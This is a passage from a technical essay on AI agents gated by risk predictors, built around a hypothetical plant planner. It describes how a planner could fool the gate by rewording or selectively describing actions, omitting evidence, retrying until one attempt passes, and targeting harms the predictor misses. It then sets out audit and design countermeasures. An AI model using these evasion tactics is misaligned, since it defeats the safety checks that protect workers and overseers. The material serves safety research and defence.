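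Using predictions only as information removes most of the reason to mislead the predictor, but it doesn't make the planner safe. A planner that loses only 5 for an injury could learn that the risk is 12% and restart anyway.

### Optional advice and compulsory checks

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as agents with no predictor, with a predictor they could consult, and with a predictor that had to approve their actions. In the main comparison, each agent and its predictor were the same model. The table gives scores out of 100 on computer workflows, where safety means staying within limits on tools, resources and the flow of information.

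| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, while optional advice helped two and hurt two. The gate was less useful in simulated household tasks, where it raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three agents, in some cases only slightly. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in those tasks.

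Part of the gate's effect doesn't depend on good predictions. On the computer workflows, replacing the predictions' content with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by another 3.5 points and cut its completion score by 10.5. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break the rules.

Zhao and colleagues also found that predictors with high overall accuracy could miss many risky actions, especially several steps ahead. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate. None of the agents had trained against the gate, so the study shows how such gates perform before a policy has learned to exploit their errors.

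### Twenty tries at the gate

In the gated version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a blocked action goes back to the agent with feedback. The agent proposes a revision, the predictor checks the revision, and this repeats until an action passes or the agent reaches a limit. Retries make sense when the revision makes the action safer, for example by removing private names from a report before publishing it. At the plant, however, the planner could revise the description without changing the restart.

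Suppose the neutral wording returns 7%, and each rewording has an independent 8% chance of returning less than the 5% limit. The chance that at least one of $n$ rewordings passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^n,$$

which is 81% for 20 rewordings. Correlated answers make this less likely. If the errors are normally distributed and any two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 45%. At a correlation of 0.8 it is about 27%, and if all the answers move together it stays at 8%.

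These figures assume that the planner rewords at random. Feedback can make its search more efficient, because a refusal that mentions coolant flow shows the planner what to leave out next time. A policy that has already learned a wording that gets a lenient response may need only one attempt.

### A concept of injury that is never applied

The predictor doesn't have to forget what an injury is for this to work. Let $z$ be the actual conditions at the plant, which the predictor has to infer from the input $x$. An ideal predictor would calculate

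$$p(\text{injury} \mid x) = \sum_z p(\text{injury} \mid z)\,p(z \mid x).$$

Its concept of injury is in the first factor, which stays fixed. The planner's description affects the second.

Suppose the restart may release steam from a vent. The chance of an injury is 40% if someone is standing nearby and 1% if nobody is. If the planner mentions that the restart coincides with a shift change, the predictor puts the chance of someone being near the vent at 15% and the risk of injury at about 7%. If the planner writes only "restart at 14:00", the predictor puts the chance of someone being there at 5% and the risk at about 3%, so the gate opens. An engineer who tested the predictor on injuries and their causes would find nothing wrong, because it would still classify a steam burn as an injury and return 40% for a restart with a worker beside the vent.

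A policy could also look for harms that the concept doesn't cover. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates predicting what will happen from judging whether the result is harmful. It points out that if the judgement fails in a few hard-to-reach situations, an agent can try to reach them. For example, a predictor that learned about injuries from accident reports might not count a solvent leak that makes workers ill years later. The policy could then describe the leak completely and honestly and still get a low estimate of harm. Lyu and colleagues' verifier had a similar gap for answers with no content.

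### When people choose the conditions

Choosing a predictor's inputs can also improve safety, if the people choosing them are careful. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a language model as a predictor of what would be observed in the world and a prompt as a condition on that prediction. For example, a user might condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask it to predict the results a year later. They consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models. One reason is that prediction is a simple objective, which they think makes it easier to train a model that actually pursues it.

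"Conditioning Predictive Models" also describes dangers that remain when people choose inputs carefully. A user can condition the model only on observations, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond being there. The model then infers whatever would best explain the observation. Suppose it is given a report that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be nearer his family, whereas one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. A badly chosen condition could lead the model to predict the output of a malicious AI.

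This argument doesn't extend to a planner that chooses its own conditions, and Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that it does. They warn against using a predictor directly for planning, because the action with the best predicted result may be one that only makes people look happy on camera. Someone who wants useful research has a reason to check that a condition means what they intended, while a planner rewarded for approvals has a reason to keep any condition that gets approvals. People can have the same incentive as the planner. A plant manager with a production target, for example, might word the question much as the planner does.

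### A predictor that vets an agent's actions

In the Scientist AI proposal, the predictor that vets an agent's actions has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that if society builds agents despite the risks, such a predictor could make them safer. Training would reward the predictor for explaining its data and never for the effects of its answers. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

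The predictor's training data would also separate claims from facts. If a company states that its product is safe, the data record that the company said so, and the predictor has to infer separately whether the product is safe. This could help against a planner's unsupported testimony about the night crew's inspection, provided that the system also labels what the planner writes in its queries as claims.

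*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, times the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. According to the paper, the share is probably tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many queries.

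A planner that chooses the queries can supply this coordination itself by picking out the predictor's mistakes that it can use. Suppose an honest predictor wrongly clears 1% of the descriptions of any dangerous step, with independent errors, and a harmful plan needs ten such steps. With one description per step, the chance that all ten pass is one in a hundred billion billion. If the planner can try 100 descriptions of each step, the chance rises to about 1%, and with 500 it rises to about 94%. Correlated errors would reduce these figures. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it explicitly excludes adversarial queries, uncoordinated honest mistakes and the safety of agents built around the predictor.

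Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious gate. For each competing theory of the world, it multiplies the theory's plausibility by the probability of harm under that theory. It then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. Suppose three theories have plausibilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the risk of a restart under them is 1%, 2% and 30%. Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 4.2%, which would open the gate. The products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.03, so the cautious gate uses 30% and blocks the restart. If the true theory is among the candidates and there is enough independent data, the chosen estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

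They tested this rule and a related one in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The related rule uses the highest risk given by any theory in a set of plausible theories. It prevented most explosions when the set was large, but it also rejected almost every action. With a small set, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

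*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the agent. Lu and Bengio combine the predictor with ordinary software controls, independent verification and human review. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". Their experiment doesn't address this problem, because the agent chose actions by their expected reward and never trained against the guardrail.

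## Detecting predictions that the policy has steered

Suppose an auditor at the plant has a log of all the planner's inputs to the frozen predictor and all the predictor's outputs. A low estimate may be correct, may reflect the predictor's own error, or may result from the planner's choice of input. To find out which, the auditor has to compare the estimate with something the planner did not choose.

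### Reference queries

A reference query is a question, fixed in advance, on the same matter as the policy's own query. For restarts, it could be a standard form that lists the reactor, the planned coolant flow, the gauge readings and the latest inspection reports, with a fixed question about the chance of an injury. The auditor sends this form to the same predictor whenever the planner sends its own query. The gap between the two answers estimates the policy's share of the steering bias. The test needs no outcomes and no access to the predictor's weights, and the auditor can run it before the restart. But the form's evidence has to come from sources that the planner can't write to.

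A single gap between two answers is weak evidence of steering, because harmless changes in wording also move the answers. If those changes give each answer a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a single gap of minus 3 points could easily be noise. An average gap of minus 3 points over 100 restarts has a standard error of only 0.28 points, so it is too large to be noise.

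The auditor can locate the source of a gap by swapping one part of the input at a time. Suppose the predictor returns 7% for the standard wording with the standard evidence and 4% for the planner's wording with the planner's evidence. If it returns 6.5% for the planner's wording with the standard evidence and 4.5% for the standard wording with the planner's evidence, most of the gap comes from the evidence. The auditor should therefore examine the planner's evidence before its wording.

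A gap shows steering but not bias, since good advice also moves predictions, as the news of the replaced relief valve did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity among human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. On 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts afterwards moved towards those of language models (a correlation of 0.20). But they also moved towards what happened, and once Spiro accounted for that, no significant movement towards the models remained. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out.

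Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can make the same comparison using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If the planner's queries give the predictor useful information, their answers will have a lower Brier score than the answers to the reference queries. Until the outcomes are known, a large gap between the two sets of answers is a reason to look more closely.

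Reference queries can't reveal an error that affects both answers. A predictor that doesn't count the slow-acting solvent leak as harmful will return a low estimate whoever writes the question.

### A held-out predictor

A held-out predictor, one that the policy never trained against, might not make the same errors as the original predictor. The auditor sends it both the planner's query and the reference query. Suppose both predictors return 7% for the reference query, but for the planner's query the original returns 4% and the held-out one returns 7%. The planner's wording probably exploits a quirk of the original predictor. Without the reference query, the auditor couldn't rule out that the held-out predictor gives higher estimates for everything.

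*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) applies the test. The researchers had improved a research agent's prompt using scores from one company's judges, then rescored the results with a judge from another company. On 12 tasks, the improvement was 0.129 on the new judge's scale and 0.069 on the original judges' scale, so it was not limited to the original judges' scores. On 48 pairs of claims and citations, the new judge agreed with a person's labels on 91.1% of decisions about relevance and 80.0% of decisions about factual support.

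Agreement between predictors is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because predictors often make the same mistakes. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions with known outcomes, and the models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from outcomes that no forecaster could have foreseen, which push every model's error in the same direction, so the figure overstates how far the models share biases.

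Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem, and models still share errors on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as predictors improve.

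Adding more predictors of the same kind therefore helps less than their number suggests. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If the errors of $J$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Taking Spiro's correlation at face value, three models are worth 1.18 independent ones.

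Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. Let judge $j$ return the score $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the true value and $e_j$ is the judge's error. For any number $h$, a true value of $q + h$ with errors of $e_j - h$ would produce the same scores. If two predictors serve as judges and both return a risk of 4%, the true risk may be 4% with no error, or 5.5% with both scores 1.5 points too low. Only outside information, such as real outcomes or a physical inspection, can distinguish the two cases.

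A predictor held out from training isn't necessarily independent. The policy that Zhou trained against three judges also fooled a larger judge that wasn't used in training. If the planner leaves a sensor reading out of its query, even a held-out predictor given that query will lack the reading.

### Consistency checks

The auditor can also test the predictor without knowing the actual outcome, by asking related questions whose answers must be consistent. Suppose the predictor, given the planner's account of a restart, puts the chance of an injury at 4%. In a separate session with the same account, it puts the chance of no injury at 93%. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong by 1.5 points or more.

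Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. One requires the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. Another requires that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both happening. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the check on opposites in 58% of cases built from prediction-site questions and 52% of cases built from news-based questions.

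Newer forecasters still make such mistakes, at least when they answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found logical inconsistencies in a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) rated most models excellent for consistency, but it compared only the possible outcomes of the same event.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the inconsistency of a whole set of answers. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. They treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit equals the smallest correction that would make the set consistent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any one answer. For example, a model gave probabilities of 40.00%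 and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. Buying a third of a unit of each range and selling a third of a unit of the combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011, so at least one answer has to change by about 1.1 percentage points to make the set consistent.

Their experiments also bear on steering because they measured how remarks added to the question affected the consistency of the answers. The main model, GPT-OSS-120B, received 60 days of a stock's returns and answered 14 related questions about the next day, each in a separate session. A note that the user had drunk coffee that morning and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% each made the answers significantly less consistent. A note expressing optimism and one giving an uninformed guess of 70% increased inconsistency the most, and irrelevant notes could raise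 it about tenfold. When the model answered all 14 questions together, the inconsistency almost disappeared, so an auditor should ask them separately.

An auditor can run the same comparison at the plant, with and without the planner's added remarks. A jump in inconsistency would suggest that the remarks push different answers in incompatible directions. But it wouldn't prove that the remarks are misleading, since naming the company or adding a real news headline also made the answers less consistent.

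A consistent set of answers can still be wrong. If the planner leaves out the faulty level sensor, the predictor may return estimates that are consistent with each other but are all too low. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always predicts 50% passes several of their checks. Across the forecasters they tested, inconsistency on the conditional-probability check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction sites and at 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Making one model more consistent on a given check did not reliably make it more accurate.

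Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they moved each set of forecasts to a nearby consistent one, which removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model that also read the forecaster's reasoning for all the related questions removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The auditor should therefore use failed checks to find questions to examine more closely, rather than treat the nearest consistent number as the right answer.

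### Calibration on chosen and assigned inputs

Real outcomes can show whether steering has made the predictions wrong. Predictions are calibrated when events occur as often as their predicted probabilities imply. Suppose the gate approved 200 restarts on the planner's queries, with an average predicted injury risk of 3%, so the expected number of injuries was 6. If 18 restarts caused an injury, the predictions were almost certainly too low, because the chance of 18 or more injuries would be below 1 in 10,000 if the restarts were independent and had the predicted risks.

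This calculation assumes that injuries happen independently. If one bad batch of seals can cause several injuries, the evidence is weaker. If injuries always came in threes, 18 injuries would be 6 accidents where the predictions implied 2, and a count that high happens by chance nearly 2% of the time.

Eighteen injuries still wouldn't show that the planner caused the error. The predictor might underestimate risk on any input, and a gate that approves only low estimates also selects for underestimates (the optimizer's curse again). The auditor needs a comparison group. For a random share of the proposed restarts, the gate uses the predictor's answer to the reference query instead of its answer to the planner's query. Suppose this group also has 200 approved restarts with an average predicted risk of 3%, and 7 injuries. If the two groups had the same injury rate, 18 or more of the 25 injuries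 would fall in the planner's group only about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the planner's inputs caused the error, though much weaker than the evidence that the predictions were too low.

Checking only one kind of input can miss a predictor's errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the example of a judge that its developers correct using labelled samples. If the judge overrates outputs that the original model rarely writes, the error shows up in samples from a model optimised against the judge, but not in the original model's samples. If the judge underrates typical outputs, the error shows up only in the original model's samples, because optimisation moves the model away from those outputs. Similarly, a predictor that does well on standard forms may fail on the planner's queries.

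Checks against labelled outcomes can work quickly where those outcomes are easy to obtain. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model during training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward used in training rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%.

At the plant, observing each outcome requires a restart, and the harms that matter most are too rare to count. Suppose the predictor puts the risk of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000. The plant would need about 30,000 restarts for a 95% chance of seeing even one explosion. A single explosion wouldn't prove that the prediction was too low, since 30,000 restarts at the predicted risk would produce at least one 26% of the time. For irreversible harms, the test also gives a result only after the event that the gate was meant to prevent. The auditor can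 count minor incidents instead, such as pressure alarms, but predictions that are right about alarms may still be wrong about explosions.

### Auditing the choice of evidence with CESS

When the gap comes from the evidence, the auditor wants to know what all the available documents would have supported. If the archive is small, the auditor can give the predictor every document. For larger collections, *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which uses the documents an agent opened to estimate which way the whole collection points.

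CESS starts from a collection of $N$ documents fixed in advance. Each document has a score $Y_i$ from −1 (it fully opposes a claim) to 1 (it fully supports it), and the target is the average score. Before the search, a model predicts each document's score as $m_i$, with an average of $\bar m$. At each round $t$ of the search, the system logs the probability $p_t$ of choosing the document that the agent chose, and the probability $s_t$ that the search would last until that round. If the search may last up to $K$ rounds and stops after $T$, the uncorrected average simply uses the documents read, while the corrected estimate is

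$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t}-m_{J_t}}{N\,p_t\,s_t},$$

where $J_t$ is the document chosen in round $t$. Dividing by $p_t$ gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to choose, and dividing by $s_t$ makes up for searches that ended early.

Take the archive with five favourable and five unfavourable inspection reports, whose average score is zero. Suppose the planner opens one report, choosing each favourable one with probability 0.18 and each unfavourable one with probability 0.02. The average score of the report it opens is 0.8. Let the prior prediction be zero for every report. A favourable report then gives an estimate of $1/(10 \times 0.18) = 0.56$, and an unfavourable one gives $-1/(10 \times 0.02) = -5$. Since the planner opens a favourable report 90% of the time, the estimates average

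$$0.9 \times 0.56 - 0.1 \times 5 \approx 0,$$

which is correct. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the logged probabilities are right and every document has some chance of selection, even when the predictions $m_i$ are poor.

But an estimate of −5 on a scale from −1 to 1 is useless by itself. CESS therefore moves the estimate part of the way back towards $\bar m$, then sets any value still outside the scale to the nearest end. Moving it halfway in this example would give 0.28 or −1, with an average of 0.15, which is no longer exactly right but is much closer than 0.8.

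Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical studies grouped by review question, and on 36 debatable claims from PERSPECTRUM. For the claims, they connected CESS to a public research agent, Open Deep Research, and replaced only the agent's search tool. They ran each search both with the supporting documents ranked first and with the opposing documents first. The table gives the average error and the average change in the estimate between the two rankings. The figures for the public agent use its first two documents. The last test used a different agent on the same claims and averaged repeated runs before comparing the rankings.

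| Test | Estimate | Error | Change with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS2, four rounds | Documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| | Prior prediction only | 0.257 | 0 |
| | CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Public research agent | Documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| | Prior prediction only | 0.240 | 0 |
| | CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 |
| PERSPECTRUM, up to ten rounds | Documents read | 0.411 | 0.957 |
| | Prior prediction only | 0.420 | 0 |
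| | Documents read, moved towards the average of earlier questions | 0.243 | 0.239 |
| | CESS | 0.310 | 0.161 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, CESS cut the error by 9.2% on MS2 and by 60.1% for the public agent. It cut the effect of ranking by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively. Most of the error reduction for the public agent came from the prior prediction, which cut the error by 58% without using the search. In the ten-round test, a much simpler method had a lower error than CESS, though its estimates depended more on the ranking.

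The main obstacle at the plant would be the logged probabilities, because the system that picks the documents has to choose at random with known probabilities and give every document a chance. If a planner always picks the same reports, the correction can't recover the rest. In that case, Xiao and colleagues report an interval instead of a single number. In a simulation where the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, the intervals always contained the right answer, but at that level of access they cover about 96% of the scale. CESS also doesn't account for wording, and it can't correct for documents missing from the collection.

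The auditor also can't use the unshrunk correction to measure how much the planner's way of choosing reports changed the evidence, compared with choosing at random. In the example, the average score of the reports opened is 0.8 with the planner and zero with random choice, so the effect is 0.8. The unshrunk correction averages zero in both cases, so the difference between the corrected estimates is zero. Xiao and colleagues prove that no estimator can both give the same correct average under every policy and show how the policies differ.

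To measure the policy's effect, the auditor has to run the search both with and without the policy's decisions. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, in which the agent either chose the documents or received random ones, and either decided when to stop or stopped at a fixed point. Differences between CESS estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.27 with the measured effects of letting the agent choose documents. Those effects were moderately repeatable for a given question, but the effects of letting the agent decide when to stop were hardly repeatable.

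### Changes of belief that someone could have predicted

The next test measures how an estimate changes as the predictor reads or reasons. Under the martingale property, the same constraint that limits the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion, later beliefs must average to the starting belief. The starting belief should therefore not predict the average change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a test that needs no outcomes. They record a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions and fit the line

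$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon.$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the model updates correctly. A positive slope means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already believed. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 90% will on average move 8 percentage points further upwards than one that starts at 10%.

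The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from prediction sites, disputed opinions from the r/ChangeMyView forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed. On small samples, its scores correlated with those of two people at 0.72 and 0.88. When one model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

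Forecasts from combinations with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores, but the study did not establish this link for decisions on papers. It also examined how models update while reasoning, not while searching for outside evidence. So it is better evidence that models reinforce their first impressions than that the score can detect a policy's steering.

A steering policy might not change the slope. If the planner's evidence lowers every estimate by 3 points, $M$ is zero and the whole effect appears in $\beta_0$, so an auditor should also check the average change. In the seal example, the naive predictor's average estimate rose from 50% to 87%. The slope can't show this rise because every seal has the same starting estimate.

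An auditor who finds an average change still has to explain it. If the predictor's first estimates were too high, good evidence would lower them on average, and the auditor would see a violation even though the predictions had improved. Random errors in measuring the first belief bias the slope downwards, because a belief that the judge scores too high at first will appear to fall afterwards. A slope near zero therefore does not prove that the predictor updated correctly.

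### Probing for motivated reasoning

Reading a trace may not reveal motivated reasoning like that of Howe and Carroll's models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use probes to look for it in the model's activations. A probe is a small predictor trained to detect some property from another model's internal numbers.

They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion weights multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once for each possible hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a hidden label marking one option as correct. They then sorted the answers:

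- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Resistant:** the model kept its original answer, which differed from the hint.
- **Aligned:** the model had chosen the hinted option without the hint as well.

Motivated answers are difficult to separate from aligned ones, because in both cases the model ends with the hinted option and a plausible argument for it. When the hint was the expert's opinion or the hidden label, the researchers also removed traces that mentioned the hint. They compared their probes with GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the question, the hint, the trace and the answer.

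Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama 3.1. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the whole trace. These early probes distinguished motivated answers from both aligned and resistant ones with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82, which is enough to choose traces for inspection but not to reject them automatically. The main probes, which can learn curved boundaries, usually beat linear ones, but for Llama, linear probes worked better when applied after the reasoning.

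Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. In one setting with Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% at the end, even though the trace never mentioned the hint.

These results come from small models and explicit hints. A planner's preference for restarts isn't written in its prompt, and nobody knows whether such probes would detect it. GPT-5 nano is also a weak baseline, so a stronger reader might do better than the probes. To train a probe at the plant, the auditor would need access to the planner's activations and many pairs of traces written with and without an incentive to get the restart approved. The auditor would also need to check that the probe still works as training changes the planner. The frozen predictor is easier to probe because its activations for a given input stay the same. But with the predictor,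 the auditor can usually remove the planner's remark and ask again, which directly shows whether the answer depended on it.

### The order of an audit

An auditor would first run the tests that take little compute and apply to every query, then use the results to decide where the other tests are worth running.

1. Write the reference queries and check the predictor's calibration on them, using past restarts with known outcomes. Otherwise the auditor can't separate the planner's influence from the predictor's own errors.
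2. Start assigning a random share of decisions to the reference queries. Outcomes accumulate slowly, so this has to begin early.
3. Send the reference query alongside each of the planner's queries, and track the average gap.
4. Where the gap is large, swap the wording, the evidence and the reasoning separately to find the source.
5. If the wording is responsible, ask related questions in separate sessions and send both queries to a held-out predictor.
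6. If the evidence is responsible, give the predictor the full archive or, if that is too large, use CESS where the selection probabilities exist. Measuring the planner's effect requires a second search with a different selection rule.
7. If the reasoning is responsible, compare the estimates before and after it, checking both the average change and the Martingale Score. Use probes if the activations are available and someone has tested the probes on similar tasks.
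8. Compare injuries with predictions in the planner's group and the randomly assigned group once there are enough outcomes.

The last step can eventually show whether a gap came from good advice or bias for common, minor injuries, but not for explosions. With explosions, the auditor has to judge an unexplained gap by the earlier tests and a person's inspection of the reactor.

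## Designs that limit the policy's choice of inputs

An audit detects steering only after the planner has written its queries. A developer can instead limit the planner's choice of inputs. But the planner also uses that choice to pass on useful facts, so most restrictions lose some information.

### Fixed questions and few retries

The simplest restriction is for the gate to accept only the auditor's reference query. The planner enters the reactor, the time and the coolant flow. Software adds the gauge readings and the latest inspection reports, and the question never changes. The planner can no longer mention the crew's good record or leave out the faulty level sensor.

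Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, supports not letting an interested party word the model's input. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics and turned each into matching statements, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Three models showed almost no sycophancy in reply to the questions and much more in reply to the statements, especially when the user sounded certain. A separate model then rewrote each statement as a question and passed on only the question. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the answering model not to be sycophantic. Rewriting helped less when the answering model did it itself, perhaps because the original statement was still in its context. The topics had no clear answers, so the study measured agreement and flattery rather than accuracy.

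The form could also include the question in two opposite versions. *SWAY* (2026) found that making models consider both a user's premise and its opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, while telling them to ignore the premise did not. The models still responded to factual evidence, though Claude Haiku sometimes over-corrected and became biased against the user's position.

The wording of a fixed question also biases the answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how 106 models respond to leading questions. The models looked mostly resistant to being led when one neutral wording was the baseline, but balanced when another was. Developers should therefore check the form's answers against past restarts. If the form returns 7% for restarts that cause injuries 5.5% of the time, developers can correct for the difference because the planner can't change the wording.

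The form may have no field for an unusual fact. When a technician replaced the relief valve, news of the repair lowered the estimate from 8% to the true figure of 3%. If the form had no field for repairs, the gate would block a safe restart. The technician could record the repair in a log that the software copies into the form, provided that the planner can't write to the log.

The gate also needs a limit on retries. If each rewording has an independent 8% chance of getting under the threshold, the planner has an 81% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 22% chance within three. The limit has to cover all requests for the same restart, or the planner could withdraw its 14:00 proposal and get a new set of attempts by submitting the same one for 14:05.

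Experiments with best-of-$n$ selection show the benefit of stopping early. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a Llama model with 3 billion weights answer GSM8K problems many times and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. However, a retry limit also stops an agent from making a plan safer in several steps, and it doesn't help against a policy that has already learned which entries get a low estimate.

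### A query writer with its own reward

A form can't cover every situation, so a developer might instead train a second model to write the questions. The planner would propose the restart, and the query writer would earn reward for the accuracy of the predictor's answer, whether or not the restart went ahead.

The Brier score is a suitable measure. If the true chance of injury is $q$ and the predictor returns $p$, the expected score is

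$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. For the restart with a true risk of 5.5%, the wordings that return 4% and 7% are equally bad, so the query writer has no reason to prefer the convenient one.

But the difference is only 0.000225 per restart, and chance affects each score much more. The accurate wording's advantage over the 4% one would take about 3,700 restarts to reach two standard errors. The query writer would therefore have to learn mostly from common events, such as pressure alarms, and might not write good questions about rare ones.

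The closest existing example is the searcher that Jiang and colleagues trained for a frozen answering model. It was rewarded for correct answers, so it gained nothing by steering the model toward any answer other than the correct one. But the experiment did not include a planner that stood to benefit from particular answers.

If the developer scores the query writer only on restarts that go ahead and counts a blocked restart as no error, the query writer could get a perfect score by having every restart blocked. Training on records from before the gate existed avoids this problem. The planner could also mislead the query writer through its description of the plan, so the query writer should receive the plan's settings and read the plant's records itself.

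An older design, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), separates the action evaluated from the action taken. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and receives feedback on the other. Suppose a planner trained this way writes "restarts are routine" in a log that the predictor reads. This may improve the feedback, but the feedback is about the other action, so training doesn't reinforce writing in the log. The method doesn't stop the planner from describing the other action misleadingly.

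### Labelling what the planner wrote

Another option is to let the planner write freely but label its text, so that the predictor doesn't take it as an ordinary observation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, most text enters the training data labelled as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter as facts. The predictor's own released answers count as interventions, which can change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

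If the predictor treated the planner's entry "Restart at 14:00, then raise output to 80%" as an intervention, its estimated probability of a hidden fault would stay at 8% instead of falling to 1%. The 8% estimate would be right for a planner that had inspected nothing, but it would leave out what a better-informed planner knew.

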